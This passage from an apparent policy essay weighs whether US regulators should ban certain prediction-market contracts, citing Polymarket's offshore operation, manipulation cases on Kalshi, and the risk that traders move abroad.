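Opponents of stricter American rules warn that traders would move to exchanges abroad, and Polymarket's history lends this some support. In January 2022 the CFTC fined Polymarket $1.4 million for offering unregistered contracts, and the company agreed to stop serving Americans. It kept operating abroad, and people traded more than $3 billion on its market for the 2024 presidential election.

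Supervision also makes it easier to punish manipulators. Dai and colleagues found 821 suspicious wallets on Polymarket's blockchain but could not identify their owners, whereas Kalshi knew that the suspicious trades belonged to Santos. The CFTC's chairman, Selig (2026), told a congressional committee that anyone who manipulates the agency's markets should expect that "we will find you", but manipulators are harder to find when the exchange is abroad and its customers are anonymous.

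A bet on a chart creates a reward for cheating that would not otherwise exist. CME Group (2026), which runs large futures exchanges, told the CFTC that no responsible exchange would list a contract whose outcome a single potential trader could decide, yet many such contracts were already available. CME has a commercial interest in restrictions on its competitors. But Kalshi was under federal supervision when it listed the "Earrings" contract, and that supervision did not prevent the fake streams or lead to a publicly named culprit.

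Nechepurenko argues that deregulation in 2025 and 2026 may make markets more liquid but their prices less reliable as public signals.

A ban can also work even if some traders go abroad. If the offshore market is much thinner, a manipulator may be unable to bet enough to recover the cost of a campaign to create attention, though cheap AI campaigns would weaken this protection.

The number of people who would follow a contract abroad probably depends on its subject. Elections have already attracted billions of dollars to an offshore exchange, so banning those bets could give up supervision without removing much of the incentive. Fewer people would probably go abroad to bet on a daily song chart, and the chart is also much cheaper to rig, so the case for refusing to list that contract is stronger.
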